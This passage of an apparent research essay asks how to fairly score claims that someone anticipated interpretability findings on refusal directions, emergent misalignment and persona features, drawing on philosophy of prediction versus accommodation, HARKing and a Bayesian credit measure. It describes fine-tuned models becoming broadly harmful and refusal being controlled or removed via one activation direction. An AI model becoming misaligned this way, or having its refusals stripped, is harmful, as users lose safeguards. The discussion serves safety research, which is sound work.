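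The word "shallow" on its own fits every row. Five dimensions are still very few in a model whose activations have 5,120, and a core common to 11 kinds of refusal also sounds shallow. The researcher would never have lost credit, mainly because the claim is too loose for any of these findings to count against it. A study would have had to find that safety training changes much of what a model knows and how it reasons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models. It adds that finding localised components for refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

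Even the separation of harm from refusal supports "shallow" only indirectly. Zhao and colleagues studied finished chat models and didn't track the harmfulness direction during safety training, so they could not say how much of it that training created. But they found that training the models further to accept harmful requests hardly changed it. This suggests that a model's refusals can change while its representation of harm stays the same, which is part of what people mean by "shallow".

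People who had seemed wrong can also gain credit after a revision. Someone might have argued in 2024 that refusal couldn't depend on one direction, because models refuse for such different reasons and in such different styles. That inference from behaviour to mechanism would have looked mistaken in June 2024 and fairly good in February 2026, although the inference had not changed.

People still cite the original finding as evidence that safety training is shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls safety training after pretraining "fundamentally shallow" and lists the single direction among the mechanistic reasons, together with the result about the first few tokens. Both findings may be true of the models that researchers tested, but "a single direction" already needed qualifying by the time the paper came out in June 2026.

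Two newer papers suggest that the number of directions may depend on how a model was trained and on where researchers look. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small open model, OLMo, and linked its concentrated refusal directions to the repetitive openings of refusals in its training data. More varied openings could spread refusal over more directions. If this holds for larger models, the "one direction" finding partly reflects how people tend to write refusals in training data.

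*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian was closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir one was almost perpendicular to it. But the researchers took both measurements at the layer that suited English, and the refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest several layers later. The claim that refusal has the same direction in every language could therefore be false at one layer, and that would not settle whether the languages use related mechanisms.

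### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Researchers disagree about how reliably emergent misalignment occurs as well as what causes it. In July 2026, *An Emergent Mirage* reported experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the initial experiments, the model recovered after 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

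The first result would have been easy to explain by saying that misalignment is only a thin layer over an aligned model. Someone who had predicted rapid recovery for this reason would have looked right until the researchers checked the lengths.

The paper also looked for an internal sign of misalignment that earlier work had reported, an abrupt turn in the path that the weights take during training. If *v*ₜ is the set of trained weights at step *t*, one can measure the turn by

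cos(*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ)

The measure is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse. It had a peak at about step 200 in the first round of training, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later rounds had many peaks, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The researchers concluded that there was only limited evidence for a stable internal sign, but they did not claim that emergent misalignment doesn't exist.

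This is weaker evidence against persona features than it may seem, because a study of activations could find a mechanism that a study of the weights misses. Nadaf prevented broad misalignment in the same model by removing a persona subspace from the activations, but removing it from the weight updates made almost no difference, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%.

Nadaf's subspace can't come from differences in length, because he compared activations on identical answers. He also checked whether it just reflected style, and about 82% of it lay outside a subspace he had built for style. Vetter et al. and Wang et al. found persona-like features with a different method. So the evidence for persona features comes from several models, but it is still mostly about models that became misaligned.

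Many models do not become misaligned when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model separately on insecure and secure code, then repeated both runs with a different random seed. They counted a model as consistently affected if insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than secure code did with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard. Three other models were affected with one seed, and the remaining seven with neither.

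The count of two depends partly on the threshold. In one run, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had a larger difference than Qwen3-235B (1.34 against 1.02 on a ten-point scale), but only the Qwen result was statistically significant. The count also depends on the training data, since bad advice misaligns some open models far more than insecure code does. A negative result can also mean the training had little effect of any kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports an average shift of 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B and suggests that the fine-tuning method may have had a limited effect on that model.

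The replication doesn't much affect guesses about what happened inside GPT-4o, where the behaviour did recur. Researchers also can't tell from a model that stays aligned which mechanism would have misaligned it. But the replication somewhat weakens guesses about language models in general. Roon's idea that narrow training selects a character from pretraining doesn't explain why seven models that were presumably also trained on text about villains were unaffected. Perhaps smaller models represent characters less well, but that would be adding to the guess after the result was known.

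Fraser's guess about reversed rules might gain a little credit. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment scores before fine-tuning tended to lose more (*r* = −0.60). They suggest that emergent misalignment erodes existing alignment, though eroding it is different from reversing it. They warn that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Models that start with higher scores can also lose more points.

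### Traces of narrow training

Even a mechanism that holds up in emergently misaligned models may not apply to ordinary safety training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including six with emergent misalignment. The method compares activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the training topic:

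δⱼ = (mean activation at token *j* after fine-tuning) − (mean activation at token *j* before)

This difference contained a great deal of information about the fine-tuning topic, though it should have contained little if fine-tuning only affected the model's behaviour on that topic. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of each model's training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

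The researchers suspect that the model overfits, learning to express everywhere what the training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned its intended lesson less well. Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest overfitting. In the runs where insecure code misaligned a model, it had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, and stopping training early often prevented the misalignment.

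Wang and colleagues found persona features by comparing models before and after narrow fine-tuning. They averaged the changes over nine models, which should have diluted the traces of any one topic, but not of anything all nine datasets shared, such as being bad answers. That is a reasonable way to study emergent misalignment, which is itself an effect of narrow training. The result is harder to apply to safety training in general, because ordinary chat training covers many subjects and behaviours at once, and the paper on traces warns that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for it. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting his subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, but his results don't show whether safety training created the subspace. A researcher who said that "safety training is shallow" therefore can't count persona features as a success without evidence from ordinary training.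 The refusal studies are better evidence because they used chat models with ordinary safety training.

### Fixing the target

Before deciding whether anyone anticipated a finding, we should write down the exact claim, the models it covers, the date of the version we are using, and the level of description. The entry for refusal could read, "As of June 2024, in 13 open chat models, adding or removing one activation direction is enough to control whether the model refuses harmful requests." Its level of description is the effect of intervening on a direction. A claim about the features that make up the direction, or about which tokens of the answer change, would need a separate entry.

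We should choose this target before checking which version favours the claimant. Otherwise a claimant can pick whichever version fits the guess, such as the 2024 wording for a guess about one direction or the 2026 wording for a guess about many. When researchers revise a finding, we should add a second dated verdict on the guess and keep the first on record. Readers can then see, for example, that the guess was right about the June 2024 claim but wrong about the February 2026 one, which neither verdict would show alone.

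The guess needs the same treatment, using only what its author wrote at the time. "Safety training is shallow" doesn't specify any models or a level of description, so it can't get credit for the June 2024 claim above. A researcher who wrote in 2023 that one direction would be enough to control refusal in most open chat models could get that credit, and would keep it after the discovery of the cones.

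## Does it matter whether the hypothesis came before the finding?

Suppose two researchers hold the same hypothesis, that one activation direction is enough to control refusal in most open chat models. One wrote it down in 2023, and the other thought of it in July 2024 after reading Arditi and colleagues' results. Only the first can claim to have predicted the results, but it is less clear whether the results support the hypothesis more strongly in the first researcher's case, since the hypothesis is the same in both.

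Philosophers discuss this question as "prediction versus accommodation". In the older usage, a result counts as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and as an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that a result supports a theory more strongly as a prediction than as an accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes mostly impress "the ignorant vulgar".

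### Why dates might be irrelevant

Bayes' rule gives Mill's side a simple argument. For two hypotheses and some evidence *E*,

P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)]

Let *H*₁ be that emergent misalignment requires existing safety training that it can undo, and *H*₂ that it does not. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally probable, and severe misalignment in a helpful-only model has a probability of 5% under *H*₁ and 50% under *H*₂. When researchers observe it, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of *H*₂. These odds depend only on the probabilities above, so they are the same whether someone proposed *H*₂ before or after the experiment.

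In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes explained why people feel that a hypothesis is worth more if it came before the evidence. Someone who proposes a hypothesis that early usually has another reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis stronger, whereas a guess made without one gains nothing by coming first. Ben Hoffman, for example, expected a central representation of good and bad because people praise good code and good conduct in the same words. That reason is as strong for someone who thinks of it after the persona-feature report as it was in February 2025.

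The philosopher Colin Howson made a similar point about adjustable hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, but one implies the result as it stands and the other only after someone adjusts it to fit. The adjusted version claims more than the original, so it must be less probable than the original and therefore less probable than the rival hypothesis. For example, Fraser's guess about reversed rules needed an extra rule against evil numbers to explain the number experiments. If the reversal had a probability of 30%, and the extra rule a probability of 20% given the reversal, the two together had a probability of only 6%. Adding the rule lowers the probability because the rule is itself improbable, and it would have lowered it just as much if Fraser had added it a year earlier.

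This argument is sound if *E* describes only the experimental result. But a reader may also know that somebody predicted the result, which is further evidence.

### Evidence that everyone already knew

The Bayesian view has an awkward consequence, which Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980. Evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if P(*H* | *E*) is greater than P(*H*). But if people already know *E*, its probability is 1, and then

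P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*)

so *E* cannot support anything. This is the problem of old evidence. By March 2025 every interested researcher knew that insecure code could misalign GPT-4o and that educational code did not. Taken literally, the formula implies that neither fact could support any explanation that someone proposed afterwards, which is absurd, since explaining those facts was the purpose of the explanations.

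Howson replied by proposing to use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing *E*. On this approach, we ask how strongly someone who knew everything else about language models in early 2025 would have expected the educational-code result under each mechanism.

People are also bad at judging how probable a finding was once they know it. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, discusses the psychologist Norbert Kerr's objection that hindsight bias might make it difficult or even impossible to reconstruct unbiased earlier probabilities. Rubin answers that hindsight bias can distort a scientist's private estimate, but that a published estimate needs reasons others can check, such as earlier data or a survey of experts. The survey that Betley's team ran before publication is a good example, but it covered only behaviour, and Howson's method requires a probability under each mechanism.

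Daniel Garber and others have given a different reply, that people can know a result for a long time without realising that a hypothesis explains it. When they find the connection, they learn something new. This describes fairly well many readers of the persona-feature report, who already knew that insecure code had a broad effect and learned that a character from pretraining would account for it. They were right to become more confident in the mechanism at that point, but someone who first saw the connection in June cannot claim to have seen it in February.

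### Success as evidence of a good method

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism with an example about coins. One person watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people give that prediction a probability of about 1/2. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people are then nearly certain that the 100th prediction is right, because the only plausible explanation is that this person has a reliable way of predicting the tosses.

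Suppose we thought at first that there was only one chance in a billion that anyone could reliably predict a coin's tosses. If someone then predicts 99 tosses correctly, a reliable method is by far the better explanation, because the chance of doing so by luck is much smaller still, about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Reciting 99 results that are already known is no evidence of a method.

Maher thinks chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleyev. In 1871, Mendeleyev's periodic table arranged 62 known elements and predicted three unknown ones in detail. Chemists were sceptical of his method of looking for patterns. When John Newlands had presented a similar pattern in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Other chemists then found two of the three predicted elements, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal before anyone had found the third. Two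 more elements added little to the data, so Maher concludes that the chemists were impressed because Mendeleyev had predicted them.

The same reasoning works for a guess about a mechanism, but much more weakly, because a person makes one or two such guesses and not 99. Suppose there are five plausible mechanisms, and that we give someone a 10% chance of having a reliable way of inferring mechanisms from behaviour. Without one, they would be right one time in five. If they name the right mechanism in advance, the probability that they have a reliable method rises to

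0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

Three correct guesses in a row would raise it to about 93%. If the person names the mechanism after reading the report, it stays at 10%. So timing matters mainly for how far we should trust the person's next guess, or the untested parts of this one.

The calculation also assumes that we chose the person before knowing how they did. If 1,000 people guess at random among five mechanisms, about 200 will be right, and about eight would be right three times in a row. Someone who hears only from the successful ones will mistake their luck for a reliable method. Maher says that predictivism depends on background conditions and fails, for instance, if we are already certain that a method is reliable or that it is random.

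Marc Lange changed the coin example to show that the difference is not really about timing. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between tails and heads. The person who watched them and the person who predicted them then seem about equally likely to be right about the 100th, because anyone can see the pattern. A successful prediction is impressive when the reasoning behind it is hidden, because the success suggests that there was some reasoning. Most guesses about emergent misalignment were a sentence or two long, so their reasoning was largely hidden. Roon gave little argument for his guess about characters from pretraining, so its later success is some evidence that he had good grounds for it. If he had published a full derivation, readers could have judged that instead.

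### Fitting the known results too closely

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, gave another reason to be wary of accommodation. Data contain errors and coincidences, so a theory that fits the data perfectly has probably fitted some of these too, and will do worse on new data. Machine learning models can overfit in this way by memorising their training examples.

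Their argument uses a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised for estimating how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a simple account has two adjustable parameters and a log probability of −12, and a complicated one has six and a log probability of −9. The complicated account fits the existing data better but has the lower score, −15 against −14, so we should expect it to predict worse.

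The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which two scientists, Penny and Annie, end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and then predicted the rest, whereas Annie saw all of it before building hers. If we can calculate a score for each theory, or if the two theories are the same, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If the theories differ and we can't calculate both scores, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

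Guesses about mechanisms are nearly always in Annie's position or worse, because nobody can count the adjustable parts of a sentence. A defender of the character account could explain why insecure code did not affect some open models by saying that smaller models represent characters less well. This might be true, or it might fit an accident of those training runs, and there is no value of *k* to subtract for it. Whether the guess came before the finding is therefore a useful substitute for the calculation. The adjusted account also predicts that models which represent characters better will be more susceptible, and a success there would show that the adjustment did more than fit the earlier results.

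Peter Lipton added a psychological reason for caution. Scientists who have to accommodate an awkward result may force their theory to fit without noticing how unnatural it has become. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, a material that burning was supposed to release, proposed that it had negative weight. Their colleagues could see the problem more easily. People who have just produced an explanation are poor judges of whether it is forced, so others have reason to be cautious when those people already knew the result.

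### Whether the hypothesis needed the evidence

John Worrall argues that time order doesn't matter in itself. He thinks the important question is whether the evidence was needed to build the hypothesis. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account shows no scientifically significant way in which time order matters, and is best seen as a less well formulated version of his own.

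He divides a theory into a core claim and some free parameters that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for instance, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can work it out from the pattern of light and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports that wavelength, but only assuming that light is a wave. It gives little independent support to the wave theory, because the physicists used it to set the wavelength. A result fully supports the core if it follows from the theory without anyone having used it to set a parameter.

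Worrall's distinction is useful for sorting the evidence for persona features. The core claim is that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining, and the identity of that character is a free parameter. Wang and colleagues settled on "toxic" by searching the features of misaligned models and reading the texts that activated them. Those texts support "toxic" if the core claim is true, but a search that always returns some feature with some label is poor evidence for the core claim itself. The "bad boy persona" in o3-mini's written reasoning is better evidence in this respect, because the researchers did not need it to choose the feature.

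In his mature view, Worrall asks whether the evidence was needed to construct the theory, not whether its author happened to use it. This avoids a common objection, that the support for a theory shouldn't depend on its author's private thoughts. It also allows a finding to fully support a hypothesis that came after it. In July 2025, someone could have started from Nardo's 2023 claim that models learn stock characters from stories, and derived from it that rewarding villainous answers will bring out a villain. The insecure-code result would have inspired the derivation without being one of its premises, so it would support the conclusion. That person still couldn't claim foresight, because Worrall's test measures the support for a hypothesis, regardless of who holds it or when they thought of it.

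### Tests that could have failed

Some philosophers have claimed that evidence used to build a hypothesis can never support it. Ronald Giere's reason was that such evidence had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo gave the counterexample of a teacher who adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students, and concludes that the average is 520. The teacher built this hypothesis from the scores, so it was certain to fit them. It is still as well supported as any hypothesis could be, because the calculation would not have given 520 if the average were different.

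Mayo requires a severe test, which a hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. She contrasts the class average with a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations would probably appear by chance. A researcher who picked them out afterwards and reported them as findings would not have tested them severely.

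Interpretability research contains both kinds of case. Subtracting one average activation from another is like calculating the class average, and nobody doubts that the result describes those activations. The claim that the resulting direction controls refusal also needed the steering experiments, which could have failed. Wang and colleagues' choice of ten directions out of 1,000 is closer to the study of infants, because the strongest of 1,000 noisy results will look impressive partly through luck. Subtracting the chosen directions from misaligned models was a more severe test, since a direction chosen by luck would probably have done little.

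An explanation proposed after the result can also pass a severe test. *An Emergent Mirage* attributed the model's rapid recovery to longer safe answers. This could have been an excuse for an inconvenient result, but most of the recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. That would probably not have happened if length had been irrelevant, so it doesn't matter whether anyone suspected length before the first experiment.

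Severity is a hard standard for a purely behavioural hypothesis about a mechanism to meet. The hypothesis "The model has become a villain inside" passes when the model praises dictators, but it would also have passed if one of the rival mechanisms had been at work. The test was severe for the claim that the behaviour had changed, but it barely tested the claim about the cause.

### Hypothesising after the results are known

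These arguments all concern what the evidence supports. Misreporting the order of events is a different problem. Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998) and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. A later post by Rubin, *The Costs of HARKing*, compares it to a Texan who fires at a barn, paints targets around the holes, and tells his friends that he is a good shot.

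Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017) distinguishes three forms of hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher can construct a new hypothesis from the results, retrieve an old one from the literature because it matches them, or suppress hypotheses that the results did not support. A researcher constructing a hypothesis might find sarcasm features in a misaligned model and then write an introduction that argues for sarcasm as the likely cause. A researcher suppressing hypotheses might guess "forgetting", "reversal" and "a persona" beforehand, then mention only the persona.

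*HARK Side of Deep Learning* describes how easily this happens in machine learning. Researchers modify a system by trial and error, keep whatever improves the score, and explain it afterwards. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, add that researchers may try several ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. An interpretability researcher who tries many layers and steering strengths before finding a direction that works is in a similar position.

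Retrieving an old post is harder to recognise as HARKing, because the post really is old. Suppose someone reads about persona features in June 2025, searches through February's posts, finds Roon's remark about characters from pretraining, and announces that people saw this coming. The date on the post is genuine, and the persona-feature report does give Roon's idea some support. But the searcher chose the post because it matched. If there were 40 guesses, each with a 5% chance of matching the eventual finding by luck, the chance that at least one would match is

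1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A single matching post is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour pointed to the mechanism. We would also need to see the posts that did not match. Thezvi's collection, which predates the report, is more useful for this than a search made in June.

Whether a hypothesis counts as retrieval depends on which result we mean. When Gwern asked whether emergent misalignment was evidence for the Waluigi effect, he was openly retrieving a 2023 idea to match a behaviour he had just learned about. But he asked several months before the persona-feature report, so although his question came too late to predict the behaviour, it was an early guess about the mechanism.

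Forming a hypothesis after the finding is an ordinary and useful way to do science, as long as the researcher says so. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, calls this THARKing, with the T standing for "transparently". For example, a researcher might write, "After seeing which features had become more active, we think a sarcastic persona may be responsible." Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who presents a result she already has as a prediction. They quote the view that lying about this would be dishonest in much the same way as fabricating data, and suggest that we object because she pretends to have better support than she has. Misstating the order would be worse still in a claim that behaviour predicted mechanism, because that claim is entirely about which came first.

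### Does a dated record add anything?

Rubin defends open HARKing and argues that even secret HARKing need not make a finding less credible. He also argues that pre-registration adds nothing when readers can inspect the reasoning directly.

His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of transparency. Historical transparency, which pre-registration provides, means showing how a researcher's final hypotheses and methods differ from the original plan. Contemporary transparency means showing how they compare with other reasonable choices, planned or not. Researchers provide it by explaining their reasoning, publishing their data, materials and code, and showing that their conclusions hold when the analysis is done in other ways.

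He gives the example of a researcher who unexpectedly finds that students who ate an apple every day were in a better mood. The researcher then looks for a theory, learns that apples contain vitamin C and that vitamin C improves mood, and publishes the hypothesis as if it had come first. Readers are misled about when the hypothesis was formed, but they can still judge the argument about vitamin C without considering the result, and then let the result change their minds. The experiment supports the argument equally whether the hypothesis came before or after the finding.

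Rubin sees little harm in hindsight bias. He thinks people who come to believe they knew something all along have still changed their minds, just without noticing. He also thinks the bias can help science, because it lets people accept new findings without feeling inconsistent. That may be true of belief in the finding, but it doesn't help someone decide how far to trust their own next guess, because for that they need to know how often they have been wrong.

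For open models, Rubin's case is quite strong, because anyone can download the weights, repeat a steering experiment, and try other layers or another judge. Bell and Kampman recommend doing this systematically with a multiverse analysis, which reports the result for every reasonable combination of choices. If subtracting a direction reduces misalignment under nearly all combinations, it hardly matters which one the researchers had planned.

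The usual reply is that readers can't see the hypotheses a researcher discarded. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* explains that a sufficiently detailed registered plan lets others compare what researchers meant to do with what they reported. Without such a plan, readers may not be able to tell a success on the first attempt from one on the twentieth.

Rubin answers that if a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and reports only the green ones, the published data will contain the other 19. He adds that if a discarded hypothesis matters to the conclusion, reviewers will probably think of it as an alternative explanation. Both answers work best for small experiments. A researcher may reject an idea about a model's internals after glancing at a list of features, leaving no trace in the data. Reviewers are also less likely to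 think of every relevant alternative for a language model, because nobody can list the possible mechanisms. And outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's internals, because OpenAI has not released its weights. Rubin concedes that many researchers don't provide enough contemporary transparency, and that pre-registration may then be of some use.

Most of this disagreement disappears if we separate whether a result is credible from whether the researcher predicted it. Rubin asks whether readers should believe a result, and good reasons, open data and repeated experiments can often settle that without anyone knowing when the hypothesis was formed. A claim of foresight is about what somebody thought at a particular time, so only historical transparency bears on it directly. The vitamin C argument may be excellent, but it can't show that the researcher expected the apples to work.

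### Explanations that come afterwards

An explanation can be correct, well supported and useful even if nobody thought of it before the finding. Wang and colleagues proposed their account of emergent misalignment after looking at the features, but it connects results that had seemed unrelated. It also suggested that blocking a persona during training should prevent broad misalignment, which Nadaf later found in his experiments.

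But now suppose that someone who has read about persona features gives a fluent explanation of why insecure code should have had this effect, and offers it as a sign that they had seen it coming. We can treat the explanation as evidence about the person. If they did foresee the mechanism, there is perhaps a 95% chance that they could now explain it well. If they did not, the chance is still perhaps 90%, because they have read the report. The likelihood ratio is

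0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

so their explanation should barely change our opinion of what they knew in February, however good it is.

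## How can a claim of anticipation be scored fairly?

Because later explanations are such weak evidence, a fair score has to rest on what people wrote before the finding, and on estimates from judges who do not know what the finding was. One procedure has six steps:

1. Find the dated statement and copy it word for word.
2. Fix the finding, including its date, the models it covers and its level of description.
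3. List the rival mechanisms, with an entry for "none of these".
4. Ask judges who do not know the finding how probable each mechanism was before the behaviour came to light, and how probable the behaviour was under each mechanism.
5. Compute the behaviour's credit from the judges' numbers. Compute the person's score separately, from the probability that the person gave.
6. Find the same person's other guesses from the same period and score those too.

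Most of these steps have precedents. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) includes some of the questions reviewers use to check medical trials for bias, such as whether the researchers finalised their analysis plan before they had unblinded outcome data. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* gives social scientists step-by-step guidelines for weighing rival explanations with explicit probabilities. The formulas come from philosophy of science and weather forecasting, and forecasting tournaments already add up a person's scores over many questions.

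We propose combining these steps, scoring the behaviour separately from the person, and using blinded judges for past claims about mechanisms. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model.

### The behaviour's credit

Let *M*₁ to *M*ₙ be the possible mechanisms and *B* the behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each mechanism once the behaviour is known:

P(*M*ᵢ | *B*) = P(*M*ᵢ) × P(*B* | *M*ᵢ) / P(*B*)

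P(*B*) = P(*M*₁) × P(*B* | *M*₁) + … + P(*M*ₙ) × P(*B* | *M*ₙ)

P(*M*ᵢ) is the prior, the mechanism's probability before anyone saw the behaviour. P(*B* | *M*ᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if that mechanism is at work. The behaviour's credit for pointing to a mechanism *M* is then

credit = log₂[P(*M* | *B*) / P(*M*)]

The unit of credit is the bit. A credit of 1 bit means the behaviour doubled the mechanism's probability, −1 means halved it, and 0 means left it unchanged.

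The sum for P(*B*) is correct only if the mechanisms are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. This is hard to achieve for emergent misalignment, because some of the proposed mechanisms may overlap. Whoever writes the list has to describe every mechanism at the same level and replace claims like "a character matters too" with claims that are incompatible with other entries.

Philosophers have argued about this formula for decades as a measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* lists it as the log-ratio measure, next to a rival called the log-likelihood-ratio measure:

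log[P(*B* | *M*) / P(*B* | not *M*)]

Milne (1996) argued for the log-ratio measure in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*. Huber (2008) showed in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* that a slight variation of the same argument supports a rival measure. The choice of measure affects how much credit a vague claim gets.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Judges who have never heard of emergent misalignment answer the question, "If training on a narrow set of bad examples made a model broadly harmful, what would be the main cause?" They give four mechanisms a probability of 25% each and, for simplicity, give "none of these" zero.

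Training a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, but training it on the same code presented as teaching material does not. The judges think this behaviour would be unlikely if the model had only forgotten its safety training, because the training should cause forgetting in both cases.

| Mechanism | Prior | Likelihood | Probability afterwards | Credit in bits |
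|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reversal | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.19 | −0.42 |
| Central representation of good and bad | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| Character from pretraining | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| Forgetting | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −2.00 |

For the character account, the calculation is

P(*B*) = 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.4

P(character | *B*) = 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.375

credit = log₂(0.375 / 0.25) ≈ 0.58 bits

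The behaviour therefore made the character account one and a half times as probable as before, but no more probable relative to its closest rival, a central representation. The difference between two mechanisms' credits is always the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which here is log₂(0.6 / 0.6) = 0. Someone who said the behaviour pointed to a character would be right that it counted against forgetting, but wrong if they meant that it favoured a character over a central representation.

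Now suppose that researchers train a model without safety training on bad examples, and that it becomes broadly harmful too. Wang and colleagues got this result with their helpful-only GPT-4o. The judges give it a likelihood of 0.05 under rule reversal, 0.6 under each of the two leading accounts, and 0.05 under forgetting. Starting from the probabilities in the table, the character account rises to

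0.375 × 0.6 / (0.1875 × 0.05 + 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.0625 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

Its total credit is now 0.96 bits, but the central representation also has a probability of 0.49. More tests like this would not help. As long as the two accounts give every result the same likelihood, neither can rise above a probability of 0.5, so its credit cannot exceed 1 bit.

Judges have to assess each further test taking the earlier results as given. An experiment on a model with no post-training would add little here, since it also tests whether the effect depends on safety training. Multiplying in its likelihoods as if it were independent would count much the same evidence twice.

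To break the tie, researchers need a result that is more likely under one account than the other. Suppose a developer removed stories about villains from the pretraining text, and bad examples then failed to make the model broadly harmful. If judges gave this result a likelihood of 0.6 under the character account and 0.2 under each of the others, the probability of the character account would rise to 0.74, for a total credit of 1.57 bits. *Alignment Pretraining* is the nearest real experiment, but it varied how the text portrayed AI rather than villains in general. It also found that changing only the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit to alignment, so researchers might use less compute by adding extra villain stories late in pretraining and looking for a stronger effect.

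### What vague claims earn

A loose hypothesis that covers all four mechanisms, such as "something bad about the code generalised", has a probability of 1 both before and after the behaviour is observed, so its credit is log₂(1 / 1) = 0.

Partly vague claims are harder to score fairly. After the insecure-code result, the probability of "either a character or a central representation" rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The log-ratio measure gives this combined claim 0.58 bits, the same as it gives each account alone. The log-likelihood-ratio measure gives the combined claim 1.58 bits and the character account alone only 0.85, so a claimant could nearly double their score by being less specific. That seems wrong for claims of anticipation and is a good reason to prefer the log-ratio here, although the log-likelihood ratio may be better for measuring how well a result separates a claim from its denial.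 Because the log-ratio doesn't penalise this kind of vagueness, anyone publishing a score should also report how many of the listed mechanisms the claim covered.

### Changing the numbers

The credit depends heavily on the likelihoods. This table changes only the likelihood of the insecure-code result under the character account.

| Likelihood under the character account | Probability afterwards | Credit in bits |
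|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The character account earns positive credit if the likelihood under it is above one third, the average under the other three mechanisms, and negative credit if it is below. Two reasonable judges could easily disagree by enough to change the sign of a small credit. The credit also depends on the estimates for the rival mechanisms. If the judges reduced the likelihood under the central representation from 0.6 to 0.2, the character account would earn a full bit, even with its own likelihood unchanged.

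The priors matter less. Raising the character account's prior from 0.15 to 0.4, with its rivals sharing the rest equally, lowers its credit from 0.68 to 0.45 bits.

Leaving out a mechanism can also distort the result. Suppose the judges add "none of these", give all five entries a prior of 0.2, and give the new one a likelihood of 0.5. The character account's credit falls slightly, to 0.51 bits. The 0.5 is partly a guess, since nobody can say what an unknown mechanism would do. But omitting the entry amounts to claiming that the list is complete, and by 2026 there were at least six explanations of emergent misalignment.

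### The person's score

A person who gave the mechanism a probability before the finding gets

score = log₂[*q*(*M*) / *b*(*M*)]

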